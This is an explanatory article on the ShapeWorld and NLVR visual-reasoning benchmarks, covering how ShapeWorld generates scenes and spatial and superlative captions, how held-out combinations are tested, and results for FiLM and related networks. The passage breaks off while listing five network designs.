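# ShapeWorld and NLVR as tests of spatial, counting and logical reasoning in vision-language models

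## What are ShapeWorld and NLVR, and what do they ask of a model?

ShapeWorld and NLVR (Natural Language for Visual Reasoning) test models that take an image and a sentence together. The image is a simple drawing of coloured shapes, the sentence makes a claim about the drawing, and the model has to decide whether the claim is true. *ShapeWorld* (Kuhnle and Copestake, 2017) describes a program that draws the shapes and writes the sentences. *A Corpus of Natural Language for Visual Reasoning* (Suhr, Lewis and colleagues, 2017) presents a collection of sentences that people wrote about similar drawings. Researchers use both to find out whether a model can handle position, extremes such as "leftmost", number and logic, while keeping other difficulties to a minimum.

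A ShapeWorld drawing in *Evaluating visually grounded language capabilities using microworlds* (Kuhnle, 2020) illustrates the task. It shows five shapes on a black square and is printed with the list of objects used to generate it. The positions below are fractions of the image's width, measured from the left edge, and of its height, measured from the top.

| Shape | Colour | From the left | From the top |
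|---|---|---|---|
| cross | yellow | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| circle | red | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| cross | red | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| cross | yellow | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| pentagon | yellow | 0.15 | 0.91 |

The first statement, "A yellow cross is to the left of a red circle", is spatial. The image has two yellow crosses. One is well to the left of the circle at nearly the same height, which is enough to make the statement true. The other is near the right edge, on the wrong side of the circle, and a reader who checks only that one will answer "false".

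"The rightmost cross is red" is a superlative statement. To judge it, a reader has to find the three crosses, ignoring the circle and the pentagon, then compare their positions and check the colour of the one furthest right. That cross is yellow, so the statement is false. The picture does contain a red cross elsewhere, so a reader who checks only for a red cross will wrongly judge the statement true.

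In *Deep learning evaluation using ShapeWorld*, Kuhnle (2019) gave the same scene a caption about number, "Most crosses are yellow." The caption is true because two of the three crosses, more than half, are yellow. The yellow pentagon doesn't affect the answer because it isn't a cross.

Kuhnle and Copestake expected people to score almost perfectly on such items, given enough time.

### True or false

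Both tests use statement verification, in which a model is given an image and a sentence and must say whether the sentence is true of the image. The ShapeWorld papers call this "image caption agreement". The format is deliberately simpler than image captioning, where a model writes its own description, or visual question answering, where it answers questions such as "What sport is this?" A picture has no single correct caption, so a captioning test needs a way to grade captions, and the usual methods give partial credit for overlap with a reference text. As Zhou, Suhr and Artzi (2017) pointed out in *Visual Reasoning with Natural Language*, true-or-false answers can be graded by plain accuracy.

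Open questions raise a different problem, because many systems of the time could answer them only by choosing from a fixed list of the 1,000 or 3,000 most common answers. Kuhnle and Copestake wanted a task that needed no such list. A yes-or-no item also states the whole claim to be checked. Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015) made this point about questions in *Yin and Yang*, noting that "Is the man playing tennis?" already contains the word "tennis", so the model only has to check the picture, a task they called visual verification.

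Random guessing gets half the items right in statement verification, so 60% is a poor score, though it might be a good one on open questions.

Both tests are meant to call for compositional visual reasoning, which is judging a sentence by combining the meanings of its parts over the objects in an image. In ShapeWorld the idea is exact, because the program works out its own answer key in this way. A word like "cross" or "yellow" acts as a filter on the list of objects. "Cross" keeps three of the five objects above, and "yellow" keeps two of those three. A relation such as "to the left of" applies to pairs of objects, one from each filtered set. A quantifier such as "most" compares the sizes of two sets, so that for the third statement the program computes

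(number of yellow crosses) ÷ (number of crosses) = 2/3,

and since 2/3 is greater than 1/2 the answer is "true".

The meaning of a sentence depends on how its words are combined as well as on which words it contains. "A pentagon is to the left of a red circle" is true of the scene, but "A red circle is to the left of a pentagon" is false, even though it has exactly the same words. A model that registers only which words occur cannot judge both sentences correctly.

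Composition should also carry over to new combinations. Anyone who knows what "red" and "square" mean can judge a sentence about a red square without having seen one. Experimenters can test this with ShapeWorld by leaving red squares out of the training data, keeping other red shapes and squares of other colours, and then testing on red squares. A system that has memorised whole combinations will fail this test, even if its training score was perfect.

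### Why drawings and not photographs

Researchers turned to drawings because they were worried about tests that used photographs. Around 2016, the standard test of visual question answering was the VQA dataset, which had some 614,000 questions written by crowd workers about 204,000 photographs. Models seemed to be doing well on it, but Zhang and colleagues noticed that little of this success required the photographs. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is". Answering "yes" to every yes-or-no question was right 68% of the time, and a network that received only the text of these questions answered more than 78% of them correctly.

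Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) gave more examples in *Making the V in VQA Matter*. Answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a", without looking at the image, scored 87%. This is partly because people wrote the questions while looking at the photograph, and hardly anyone asks whether there is a clock tower in a picture unless there is one. The models had learned such patterns. Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, found that the models often settled on an answer after half the question and often kept the same answer when the image changed.

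On the original dataset, Goyal and colleagues measured 48% for a text-only network, 54% for a similar network that also had the image, and 60% for the winner of that year's VQA competition. The image helped, but a model could get most of the score without it.

Their remedy was to give each question a second, similar photograph with a different answer. The competition winner, still trained on the old data, dropped to 54% on the balanced set. But workers couldn't find a suitable second photograph for 22% of the questions, because in 2016 they had to rely on existing photographs. Zhang and colleagues had tried the same thing with clip-art scenes, which workers could edit until the answer changed. If the question was whether a cloud covers the sun, for example, they could drag the sun into open sky. These workers failed on only about 6% of the test questions.

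*Evaluating multi-modal deep learning systems with micro-worlds* (Kuhnle and Copestake, November 2016) proposed generating every scene from scratch instead of using photographs with human captions, and treating each image as a tiny world against which to check statements. The experimenter would then decide what was in the picture and what the sentence said about it, and visual noise could no longer explain a model's errors. In Kuhnle and Copestake's experiments the next year, a network trained only to name shapes and colours was right about 98% of the time, so failure to recognise shapes is unlikely to explain the errors of models from that period.

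The best-known test of this kind is CLEVR, by Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016), which pairs computer-generated scenes of simple solid objects with questions built from templates. According to *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of such tests, each question comes with a short program of reasoning steps, such as selecting the red objects, finding the objects to their left and counting those.

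NLVR's control for language bias seems to have worked, at least against the simplest shortcuts. A text-only model scored 57% on the public test set, one point more than always answering "true".

Drawings sacrifice realism, as Kuhnle acknowledged. He wrote that a test of counting with abstract shapes would not by itself be a good way to evaluate a system for estimating the size of a crowd. He compared ShapeWorld to unit tests in software engineering, which check one small function in isolation and don't replace testing the whole program. On this view, a system that cannot tell whether a cross is to the left of a circle probably lacks something basic, but passing the test doesn't show how well a system would handle anything messier.

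### A generator and a corpus

The two tests differ most in where their items come from. ShapeWorld is a program that generates them. The experimenter chooses the shapes, colours, number of objects and kind of statement, and the program produces any number of new image-sentence pairs, using a formal grammar of English to write the sentences. A typical sentence is "A red circle is to the left of a cyan semicircle." The sentences are grammatical but rather stiff, and in 2017 they used fewer than a hundred content words, such as nouns and adjectives.

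NLVR is a fixed corpus of 92,244 sentence-image pairs, built from 3,962 different sentences that people wrote to tell sets of drawings apart. Each image has three boxes, each holding up to eight objects, so a sentence can describe the boxes as well as the shapes. One of the easier sentences is "There is a black item in every box." A harder one, "There is exactly one black triangle not touching the edge," combines an exact number, a negation and a spatial relation, and nobody had to program that combination in advance. Zhou and colleagues found that 66% of NLVR sentences refer to an exact quantity, compared with 12% in the VQA dataset.

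This affects what one can learn from a score. An experimenter who suspects that a model confuses left with right can use ShapeWorld to generate thousands of items that test exactly that, which no fixed corpus allows. But two studies that report "ShapeWorld" results may have used different settings and items, so their scores may not be comparable. Scores on the same NLVR test set are comparable, and the sentences have some of the untidiness of real language, but when a model gets one wrong, the sentence may contain four or five possible causes.

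Every image in both tests has an underlying structured representation, a list of objects and their properties like the table above. Suhr and colleagues released the NLVR representations with the corpus, so researchers can give a model the list instead of the image and test how well it does without visual input.

### The models, then and now

The systems of 2017 were small networks that learned this one task. In a typical design from Kuhnle and Copestake's experiments, one network turned the pixels into a row of numbers and another did the same for the sentence. The system then multiplied the two rows entry by entry and used the result to compute a verdict. They trained the whole system on 640,000 pairs generated by ShapeWorld (5,000 rounds of 128) and tested it on new scenes. Suhr and colleagues set aside 74,460 of the NLVR pairs for training.

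Current vision-language models are general-purpose systems that take images and text and answer in text. They most commonly have an image encoder, a connection and a language model. The encoder is a network already trained on a very large number of images, often by matching them to their captions. It divides the image into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The connection converts these lists into visual tokens, which have the same form as the language model's word inputs. The language model then processes the visual tokens and the request's words as one sequence and writes its reply one piece at a time.

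So an error can start in more than one place. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Visually Descriptive Language Model for Vector Graphics Reasoning*, argued that widely used encoders such as CLIP often fail to capture fine visual detail, in which case the language model never receives the information it needs. *GeoWorld-VLM* (2026) offers some support for this, because its method improved answers about relations such as "above" and "under" by changing only the vision side, without retraining the language model.

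Researchers usually test these models "zero-shot", meaning without any training on the test's own data. The model gets the image, the statement and an instruction to say whether the statement is true. This changes what a score means. For a system trained on ShapeWorld, a high score shows that such a network can learn the task from several hundred thousand examples, though it may have learned some quirk of the examples instead. A model tested zero-shot has had no training set from which to learn those quirks, so its score is better evidence of abilities it already had. But the experimenter no longer controls what the model was trained on. It was easy to hold red squares out of training for a network trained only on ShapeWorld, but this is impossible for a model already trained on a large part of the internet. NLVR has been public since 2017, so that training data may well include some of its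 sentences.

Wang and colleagues' 2024 benchmark included zero-shot tests on NLVR and on ShapeWorld's spatial and superlative statements among its nine tasks on simple drawings. ShapeWorld also has uses outside statement verification. *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* (Samiei, Jamalkhah and Soleymani Baghshah, 2026) used its images to study how two artificial agents develop their own code in a game where one describes a drawing and the other tries to pick it out of a hundred. When agents trained on drawings with one shape were tested on drawings with two, the accuracy of the best unadapted system fell from 89% to 48%.

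## How does ShapeWorld make its spatial and superlative statements?

ShapeWorld generates each scene before the sentence about it. One part of the program samples a list of objects and draws them, a second part builds a claim about the objects, and a third turns the claim into English. Because the answer key comes from the object list, nobody has to label the test items by hand. Newer tests such as *StateSight* (2026), a generated benchmark of spatial problems for vision-language models, still work this way.

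### Sampling and drawing the scene

The program sets the number of objects in a scene, then adds them one at a time. Each object gets a random shape, colour, position, size, rotation and shade (a shift of the colour towards black or white). In 2017 Kuhnle and Copestake used eight shapes and seven colours, and drew each scene at 64 by 64 pixels. Rectangles and ellipses also got a random width-to-height ratio between 2 and 3, so that they would not look like squares or circles.

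If a new object breaks a rule, the program discards it and samples another. In the version Kuhnle described in 2020, the experimenter can forbid overlap or let one object hide up to a quarter of another. Two overlapping objects of the same colour must differ in shade by at least 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, so that a viewer can tell them apart.

The table gives the full record of Kuhnle's scene of three crosses, a circle and a pentagon, with letters added. Here x is the distance from the left edge and y is the distance from the top.

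| | Object | x | y | Size | Shade | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yellow cross | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.10 | −0.24 | 0.06 |
| B | red cross | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| C | yellow pentagon | 0.15 | 0.91 | 0.09 | −0.16 | 0.27 |
| D | red circle | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.12 | −0.12 | 0.53 |
| E | yellow cross | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.09 | −0.42 | 0.73 |

Rotation affects only the drawing. Captions can refer to all the other properties.

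A generator could also start from a sentence and build a scene to fit it, as was done for the COG dataset. That makes it easier to keep the sentences balanced and unambiguous, but Kuhnle expected that constructing scenes for a purpose would create biases that are hard to track down. ShapeWorld starts from a random scene instead. Random scenes provide examples of simple claims more often than of complicated ones, so the sentences can become unbalanced. Kuhnle accepted this because a world of coloured shapes needs so few words that he thought he could keep the problem small.

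### From objects to a sentence

To limit the lopsidedness, the program makes most of its choices about the caption before it uses the scene. It picks the sentence pattern and the relation, and decides whether the caption will be false and, if so, which part will be wrong. It then takes shapes and colours from the scene to fill the remaining gaps. If it made these choices from the scene too, the captions would reflect the statistics of random scenes. For example, specific descriptions such as "red square" would mostly come with small numbers and vague ones such as "shape" with large numbers, and a network could learn that pattern instead of the task.

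Some captions don't fit a given scene, so the program has to sample again. Kuhnle and Copestake also acknowledged that they couldn't always make every possible caption equally likely.

At this point the claim is still a nested structure rather than a sentence. For "A pentagon is above a green ellipse", the structure is a claim of existence with "pentagon" as its subject, a relation (direction −1 on the vertical axis) and "green ellipse" as the object of comparison. The program translates each piece into a fragment of a graph and joins the fragments. The nodes are word meanings, and the links show what applies to what. "Above" links to both "pentagon" and "ellipse", while "green" links only to "ellipse".

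The program then passes the graph to software that uses the English Resource Grammar, a large hand-built grammar, to find an English sentence with that meaning. The grammar ensures that articles and verbs are correct, as in "an ellipse" and "two squares are". Some graphs must first be simplified. For example, joining the fragments may give "A square is a red shape", which a rewriting rule shortens to "A square is red."

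This method is elaborate for such short sentences, and CLEVR uses only templates, which are ready-made sentences with gaps. Kuhnle chose the more elaborate method because it scales. A new shape needs one new fragment, which every sentence pattern can then use. He produced simple captions in Chinese by switching to a Chinese grammar and replacing the table of fragments.

The program can also run this process backwards, taking a sentence from elsewhere, recovering its claim and checking it against the object list. *Going Beneath the Surface* (Xie, Sherborne and colleagues, 2019) used this to grade captions written by neural networks. In one of its scenes, the caption "A semicircle is below a gray triangle" is true and "A semicircle is to the left of a triangle" is false, but scoring by word overlap would still give the false caption a high mark.

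### When "to the left of" is true

A spatial statement needs one object of each description, standing in the right relation. Let S be the set of objects that fit the first description and R the set that fit the second. "An S is to the left of an R" is true if there is an object a in S and an object b in R for which

x(b) − x(a) > max(ε, |y(b) − y(a)|).

Here ε is a small safety margin. So b must be further right than a by more than the margin, and the horizontal gap must be larger than the vertical one. The statement is false if, for every a in S and every b in R,

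x(b) − x(a) < −ε,

which means that every a is clearly to the right of every b. If neither condition holds, the program treats the statement as ambiguous and discards it. The rules for "right", "above" and "below" are the same with the signs or axes changed.

For the statement "A red cross is to the left of a red circle," the only red cross is B and the only red circle is D. The horizontal gap between them (0.80 − 0.49 = 0.31) is slightly larger than the vertical gap (0.65 − 0.37 = 0.28), so the statement is true. If the cross were 0.04 lower, the vertical gap would be 0.32 and the program would discard the statement.

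"A red circle is to the left of a red cross" is false. There is again only one pair to check, and x(B) − x(D) = −0.31.

The program will never pair this scene with the statement "A yellow cross is to the right of a red circle." Cross E is 0.12 to the right of the circle, which many people would accept as enough to make the statement true, but it is also 0.36 lower, so the program does not count the statement as true. It can't count it as false either, because E isn't to the left of the circle.

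Kuhnle set the margins wide to exclude controversial cases, and did not base them on where people's judgements change. ShapeWorld therefore tests only clear cases, so a perfect score doesn't show how a model would handle doubtful ones.

The word "a" also means that a reader can confirm a statement by finding one suitable pair of shapes, but has to rule out every pair to be sure it is false. In a scene with three squares and two circles, the reader would have to rule out six pairs to be sure that "A square is to the left of a circle" is false.

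### "The left circle" and "the leftmost circle"

*What is needed for simple spatial language capabilities in VQA?* (Kuhnle and Copestake, 2019) distinguishes three ways of wording a spatial statement. In the explicit wording, the relation is the main claim, as in "A square is to the left of a circle." In the comparative and superlative wordings, the relation only picks out an object, and the claim is about that object's colour or shape, as in "The left square is red" (comparative) or "The leftmost square is red" (superlative). ShapeWorld can word most of its relations in all three ways.

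| Property compared | Explicit | Comparative | Superlative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | X is to the left (right) of Y | the left (right) X | the leftmost (rightmost) X |
| Vertical position | X is above (below) Y | the upper (lower) X | the uppermost (lowermost) X |
| Distance from Z | X is closer to (farther from) Z than Y | the X closer to (farther from) Z | the X closest to (farthest from) Z |
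| Depth | X is in front of (behind) Y | none | none |
| Size | X is smaller (bigger) than Y | the smaller (bigger) X | the smallest (biggest) X |
| Shade | X is darker (lighter) than Y | the darker (lighter) X | the darkest (lightest) X |

Depth relations have only the explicit wording because "in front of" requires overlapping objects, and random scenes rarely contain the arrangement the other two wordings would need. If the experimenter forbids overlap, scenes have no depth relations.

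A superlative statement has three parts to check. There must be a set S of at least two objects that fit the description, the set must have a clear extreme member, and that member must have the stated property. Kuhnle spelled out the rule for "the biggest". Adapted to position, it requires an object m in S such that, for every other object b in S,

x(b) − x(m) > ε.

"The leftmost S is P" is then true if m has the property P and false if it doesn't.

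For "The uppermost cross is yellow", S contains A, B and E, whose distances from the top are 0.28, 0.65 and 0.73. Cross A is the highest by 0.37, and it is yellow, so the statement is true.

For "The leftmost yellow shape is a cross", S contains the yellow shapes A, C and E. C is furthest left, at 0.15, and the next is A, at 0.47. C is a pentagon, so the statement is false, even though A and E are crosses.

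The statement "The leftmost cross is yellow" shows why the margin is necessary. Crosses A and B are at 0.47 and 0.49, a difference of little more than one pixel in an image 64 pixels wide. If ε is larger than 0.02, no cross is clearly the leftmost, so the statement can't count as true.

The comparative wording needs exactly two matching shapes. The program won't produce "the left cross" for this scene because there are three crosses. "The left red shape is a cross" is acceptable because B and D are the only red shapes, and the statement is also true.

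The program compares the sizes of objects only if they have the same shape, because people can misjudge the relative size of different shapes. It therefore can't use "the biggest red shape" in this scene, where one red shape is a cross and the other a circle. Similarly, it compares shades only between objects of the same colour.

### Making a false statement

Kuhnle and Copestake described two ways to make a false item. The program can keep a true caption and sample a different scene, or keep the scene and alter the caption. They altered spatial captions by either reversing the direction or giving one of the two objects a random attribute. In Kuhnle's later account, the program starts from a true caption and usually changes a single detail. He wanted false captions to be plausible and as close as possible to true ones, so that a model would have to process the whole sentence.

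The program has to check the altered caption against the object list, because a small change doesn't always make a sentence false. "A red circle is above a yellow cross" is true of the scene above, since circle D is well above cross E and only slightly to one side. Reversing the direction gives "A red circle is below a yellow cross." D is clearly not below E, but it is 0.09 lower than the other yellow cross, A. Because A is so far to the side, the new caption isn't true, but it isn't clearly false either, so the program has to try another change. Changing "yellow" to "green" in the original caption works, because the scene has no green cross.

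However, these two kinds of alteration require different abilities. A model has to compare positions to reject a caption with the direction reversed, but it can reject "A red circle is above a green cross" without spatial reasoning, by detecting that there is no green cross.

The program also removes captions whose truth doesn't depend on the picture, such as "A square is a square" and "A square is a circle." By default it keeps repetitive captions if their truth does depend on the picture, such as "A square is a red square." It also allows words that a particular scene makes unnecessary, such as "red" in "a red square" when every square is red.

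### Two objects or ten

Some experiments use scenes with only two objects for spatial statements, while others add distractor objects. Xie and colleagues made a set of each kind, as did Kuhnle, Xie and Copestake (2018) in *How clever is the FiLM model, and how clever can it be?* Kuhnle, Xie and Copestake's two-object set used only the relations left, right, above and below.

A scene with two objects requires almost no searching, because a true caption must be about those two objects. A scene with n objects has n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so two objects give 2 pairs, five give 20 and ten give 90. With more objects, it is also more likely that several fit the same description, as the two yellow crosses do here.

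Distractors also mean that a model has to use more of the words in a caption. Suppose a scene contains a red square and a blue circle, and the caption is "A red square is to the left of a blue circle." A model can judge this correctly by finding something red and something blue and comparing their positions, without recognising either shape. If the scene also has a red triangle on the far side of the circle, the model has to distinguish the square from the triangle. Kuhnle and colleagues suspected that without distractors, a network can memorise whole combinations of colour and shape, with little need to learn the two separately. Their network's accuracy on two-object scenes was 85% on familiar combinations but only 61% on a test set that included new ones.

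Superlatives depend on distractors even more. If every object in a scene is a cross, the leftmost cross is the leftmost object, so a model can ignore the word "cross" and still pick the right one. In the five-object scene, the leftmost object is the pentagon, so a model that ignores the noun will pick the wrong object.

But a scene with too many objects may become hard for other reasons, such as crowding and overlap. Kuhnle and Copestake used four to ten objects per scene in their 2019 experiments.

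### Held-out combinations and numbers

A generator lets the experimenter choose how the test data differ from the training data. Eight shapes and seven colours give 56 combinations. In 2017 Kuhnle and Copestake trained their networks on 50 of these. They kept red squares, green triangles and blue circles for validation (trial runs during development), and yellow rectangles, cyan ellipses and magenta crosses for the final test.

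Withholding six of the 56 shape-colour combinations is a mild test, since a network still sees every shape in at least six colours. Kuhnle later withheld 13, which left pentagons in only three of the seven colours and grey on only four of the eight shapes. This lets researchers measure how much variety a network needs before it can use a colour or shape independently.

The number of objects can differ too. In one of the 2017 sets, training scenes had one, two, three or five objects, validation scenes had four and test scenes had six. Validation and test scenes aren't equally demanding, because four is within the range the network has seen and six is above it. In later work, Kuhnle withheld scenes with 5, 10 and 15 objects.

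Machine learning researchers usually split one collection of data at random, so that the test set resembles the training set as closely as possible. A network can do well on such a test by interpolating, which means handling new examples of familiar kinds. Kuhnle also wanted to test extrapolation. Understanding the parts of a description makes learning efficient, because somebody who has learned eight shapes and seven colours can understand 56 descriptions. He conceded that people can also generalise in ways that may involve more than recombining familiar parts, as when they work out that there is no biggest number. Testing on held-out combinations doesn't measure that ability.

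The separation was also incomplete. Red squares never appeared in the training pictures, but the program could produce the phrase "red square" in a false training caption by altering a colour or shape. A network could therefore learn that captions with this phrase are false, which is the opposite of what the experimenter intended.

### Testing one ability at a time

Kuhnle's comparison with unit tests in software was part of a wider argument about what fixed benchmarks can show. He distinguished testing how well a model does a practical job from testing whether it has a particular ability. A large, fixed set of realistic examples suits the first purpose because everybody can compare systems on it. In his view, researchers had been using such benchmarks to test for particular abilities.

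A mixed benchmark gives one score for many abilities, so if a new model scores two points higher than the last one, its designers may credit a new ability to reason about relations. Kuhnle asked why such an ability would add only two points. If the model had acquired it, one would expect a large jump on the items that need it. He argued that researchers should assume a model lacks an ability until there is strong evidence that it has it.

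In ShapeWorld, a unit test is one complete set of choices for the generator, such as scenes with four to ten objects and captions with "leftmost" or "rightmost". Ideally, the model scores either near 100% or well below, so that the result is close to a pass or a fail. When a model fails, the experimenter can change one setting, perhaps using fewer distractors or removing overlap, and test again to find the cause. Investigators varied test conditions in the same way with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, and found that it was probably responding to tiny, unintended cues from the questioner. In slides from 2017, Kuhnle objected that researchers can't easily modify or extend CLEVR and NLVR, which rules out this kind of follow-up.

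The comparison with software has limits, some of which Kuhnle pointed out himself. A programmer usually knows the smallest unit of a program, but "understanding left and right" can always be divided further, for instance by the distance between the objects. An artificial test may also measure a simpler ability than its designer intended, as the two-object scenes probably did.

A more serious difficulty is that ShapeWorld usually supplies the training data as well as the test. Training a network only on relational captions isolates relational ability, but it also removes simpler examples that might have helped the network learn. Kuhnle and colleagues found that a network that learned nothing from relational captions alone could learn them after training on easier captions. A network may therefore fail a unit test because of its training data rather than because it can't learn the skill. This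 objection doesn't apply to a general-purpose model that is already trained.

### Why scores from different papers don't compare

ShapeWorld has no single test set, so two published scores can come from very different items. For example, a configuration file that the GitHub user jayelm (2021) published in *L3's ShapeWorld dataset* specifies scenes with four or five objects, no overlap and no held-out combinations. The table compares this configuration with some of the other spatial sets.

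| Set | Objects per scene | Relations |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhnle and colleagues, simple | 2 | left, right, above, below |
| Kuhnle and colleagues, relational | up to 14 in training | the same four, plus distance, size, shade, and same or different shape or colour |
| Kuhnle and Copestake, explicit | 4 to 10 | the same four, plus distance and depth |
| Xie and colleagues, several shapes | several | left, right, above, below |
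| jayelm | 4 or 5 | left, right, above, below |

The effect on scores can be large. FiLM is a network design in which the sentence adjusts how the network processes the image. In 2018, Kuhnle and colleagues measured 51% for FiLM on superlative statements, about what guessing would give. A year later, Kuhnle and Copestake measured about 97% for FiLM on statements they also called superlative.

The earlier set included size and shade ("the biggest", "the darkest"), while the later one was purely spatial. Training for twice as long can't be the main reason the second network did better, because that network had almost solved the task in well under the first network's total training time. Overlapping objects can't explain the earlier failure either, since the 2018 scenes had none. Kuhnle thought the likely causes included differences in the networks' settings and an older version of ShapeWorld.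 He advised readers to compare his scores only with others from the same experiment and not to treat them as "absolute benchmark scores".

Even two groups with identical settings would normally test on different items. In the program's instructions, Kuhnle and Copestake recommended generating new data for the final evaluation. This prevents a model from benefiting from items it has already seen, and with thousands of items the differences between samples should be small. However, Kuhnle found that generating the data took much longer than training a network, so for his own comparisons he generated 500,000 training items and 10,000 test items of each kind once and reused them for every model.

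Publishing the configuration, as jayelm did, lets others generate items of the same kind if they also use the same version of the program. The safest way to compare two models directly is to run both on the same stored items.

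## Can a network learn spatial relations and superlatives from ShapeWorld?

The networks tested on ShapeWorld in 2018 and 2019 could learn spatial relations and superlatives, but only under some conditions. They were small and trained from scratch, so they learned everything, including what a circle looks like, from ShapeWorld items. General-purpose models have since replaced them, but the results are still useful because the experimenters controlled all of the training and could change it to see when learning succeeded.

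### How FiLM works

Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, presented the design at the centre of these experiments. The name stands for "feature-wise linear modulation". An image network first turns the picture into a stack of 128 feature maps. Each map is a coarse grid of numbers, and each number records how strongly some pattern appears at that place in the picture. A second network reads the sentence and compresses it into a single row of numbers. From this row FiLM computes two numbers for every map, a scale γ and a shift β, and replaces each value F in the map with

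γF + β.

Suppose, for simplicity, that one map responds to red and another to blue. If the sentence is about a red cross, the network can multiply the red map by a large number and the blue map by 0, which removes blue from later steps. FiLM repeats this in four successive layers. Each layer combines every cell of the grid with its neighbours, then rescales the maps using new values of γ and β computed from the same sentence. After the last layer, the network keeps only the highest value in each map, and a small classifier turns those values into an answer.

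Accuracy depends much more on the scale, γ, than on the shift, β. When Perez and colleagues replaced γ in a trained network with its average over all questions, accuracy on CLEVR fell by 65 percentage points. Doing the same to β lowered it by one point.

Each γ and β applies to a whole feature map, so the sentence can strengthen or weaken the response to "red" across the whole picture but not in the left half alone. The network has to get information about position in some other way, and much of the 2019 work was about how.

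FiLM scored 97.7% on CLEVR, compared with 92.6% for people. CLEVR has many questions about what is left of, right of, behind or in front of something, so one would expect FiLM to handle "A red cross is to the left of a yellow shape."

### What FiLM learned in 2018

Kuhnle and colleagues tested this expectation. They chose FiLM because it was one of the simplest designs to score so well on CLEVR and, unlike some rivals, didn't need a program of reasoning steps for each question. They generated 500,000 training items for each kind of statement and trained a new network on each set for 100,000 training steps, or about 13 passes through the data.

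They then measured accuracy on 10,000 validation items and 10,000 test items. The validation items were of the same kinds as the training items. The test items could also include six held-out combinations, such as red squares, and scenes with 5, 10 or 15 objects, numbers that never occurred in training.

| Statements | Example | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence, one object in the scene | "There is a red circle." | 100.0% | 87.2% |
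| Existence, more objects | "A red shape is a circle." | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Logic | "There is a cyan square or a circle is green." | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| Number | "At least two shapes are green." | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| Quantifiers | "More than half the pentagons are red." | 97.7% | 97.0% |
| Spatial, two objects in the scene | "A square is above a circle." | 85.1% | 61.3% |
| Relational | "A red cross is to the left of a yellow shape." | 50.6% | 51.0% |
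| Comparative | "The left circle is blue." | 52.9% | 53.2% |
| Superlative | "The lowermost yellow shape is a circle." | 50.8% | 50.2% |

FiLM mastered existence statements within 10,000 training rounds and was nearly perfect on logic, number and quantifiers after about 60,000. It did little or no better than chance on the last three kinds in the table. The relational set included comparisons of size, shade and distance as well as direction, but Kuhnle and colleagues got the same result when they kept only the spatial relations.

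Difficulty with spatial relations alone doesn't explain a score as low as 50.6%. ShapeWorld makes some of its false captions by changing a colour or shape, so a network that ignored the relation and only checked that both objects were present should have done noticeably better than chance. The same design had learned to check for objects very quickly when it was trained on existence statements. FiLM seems not to have started learning at all when it was trained only on relational captions.

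The two-object scenes were the exception, but FiLM's accuracy on them stayed near 75% for about 50,000 rounds before climbing to 85%. It was still rising when training stopped. Two older designs scored 81% and 82% on the same scenes, so FiLM's advantage was small.

The drop from 85.1% to 61.3% on the test items suggests that the network had partly memorised combinations of colour and shape. These scenes always have two objects, so a change in number can't explain the drop, and the remaining explanation is that the test combinations were held out of training.

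Kuhnle and colleagues suspected that a lack of distractors encourages memorising, and the two rows on existence statements support this. Both rows use the same kind of caption, but the score fell by 13 points where scenes had a single object and by only 0.1 where they had more. Perez and colleagues had seen something similar with FiLM on a version of CLEVR in which cubes and cylinders swapped colours between training and test. FiLM's accuracy fell from 98.3% to 75.6%, and they found it had learned, for example, that cubes are not cyan.

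Memorising may not account for the whole drop. In later experiments with several network designs, Kuhnle found 28–30% accuracy on existence statements that named a held-out combination, whereas guessing would give about 50%. These networks were rejecting the unfamiliar phrases, probably because "red square" had occurred in training only in false captions. Some of the two-object errors in 2018 could have the same cause.

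### Easier examples first

FiLM could learn relational statements if it started with easier ones. Kuhnle and colleagues trained the network on two-object scenes, then continued training it on the full relational set. Accuracy rose sharply at first, passed the network's earlier 85% within 40,000 rounds, and reached about 95% after 100,000. It also reached about 95% on a set that added negated relations.

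This network had 200,000 rounds of training in total, twice as many as the one that failed, and the study doesn't report a network trained on relational statements alone for that long. But the extra training is unlikely to explain the difference, since the pretrained network improved almost immediately and the other had made no progress in 100,000 rounds.

The researchers also trained the network on easy two-object statements mixed with harder relational ones. It reached about 95% accuracy this way too, but only within a narrow range of proportions. Accuracy stayed at chance with 45% easy items and with 60%. The failure at 60% is odd, because more easy items should not have hurt if they simply gave the network a foundation. Kuhnle and colleagues showed one learning curve for each proportion, so some of these differences may have come from the random starting values of each run rather than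 the proportions.

Results on broader mixtures were just as unpredictable. FiLM learned every statement type in mixtures that combined existence, logic, number and quantifier statements with one of the three difficult sets. It also learned comparatives and superlatives together. It failed on most mixtures that contained relational statements and another difficult set. Replacing the relational statements with the version that included negation was enough to make FiLM fail on the two-way mixture that had worked.

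Kuhnle and colleagues suspected that FiLM could learn CLEVR's spatial questions because CLEVR is itself a mixture of easy and hard questions. More broadly, their results suggested that success could depend on details of the mixture that nobody normally checks, although researchers often assumed that a network would learn every skill it needed from one large, varied dataset.

Overlapping objects could also prevent learning. In the first version of the experiment, one object could cover up to a quarter of another. FiLM still scored 99.7% on existence statements but only 55% on number statements. Reducing the permitted overlap to 17.5% made no difference, and reducing it to 10% helped slightly. At 5% the score on number statements reached about 73%, and with no overlap it was almost perfect. Kuhnle and colleagues thought that seeing a shape against another object's colour, instead of the black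 background, might disrupt learning. Here too, a network trained first on existence statements could then learn number statements, even with the overlap.

### Five designs on purely spatial statements

A year later, Kuhnle and Copestake compared FiLM with four other designs on spatial statements only. Each of them had an image network and a sentence network, and they differed mainly in how they combined the two:

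- The baseline reduces the image to one row of numbers and then joins it to the row for the sentence.
- SAN uses the sentence to decide how much weight to give each part of the image, and does this twice.
- RelNet considers every pair of grid cells together with the sentence.
- MC, short for "multimodal core", attaches the sentence to each cell separately.
- FiLM rescales the feature maps in the way described above.

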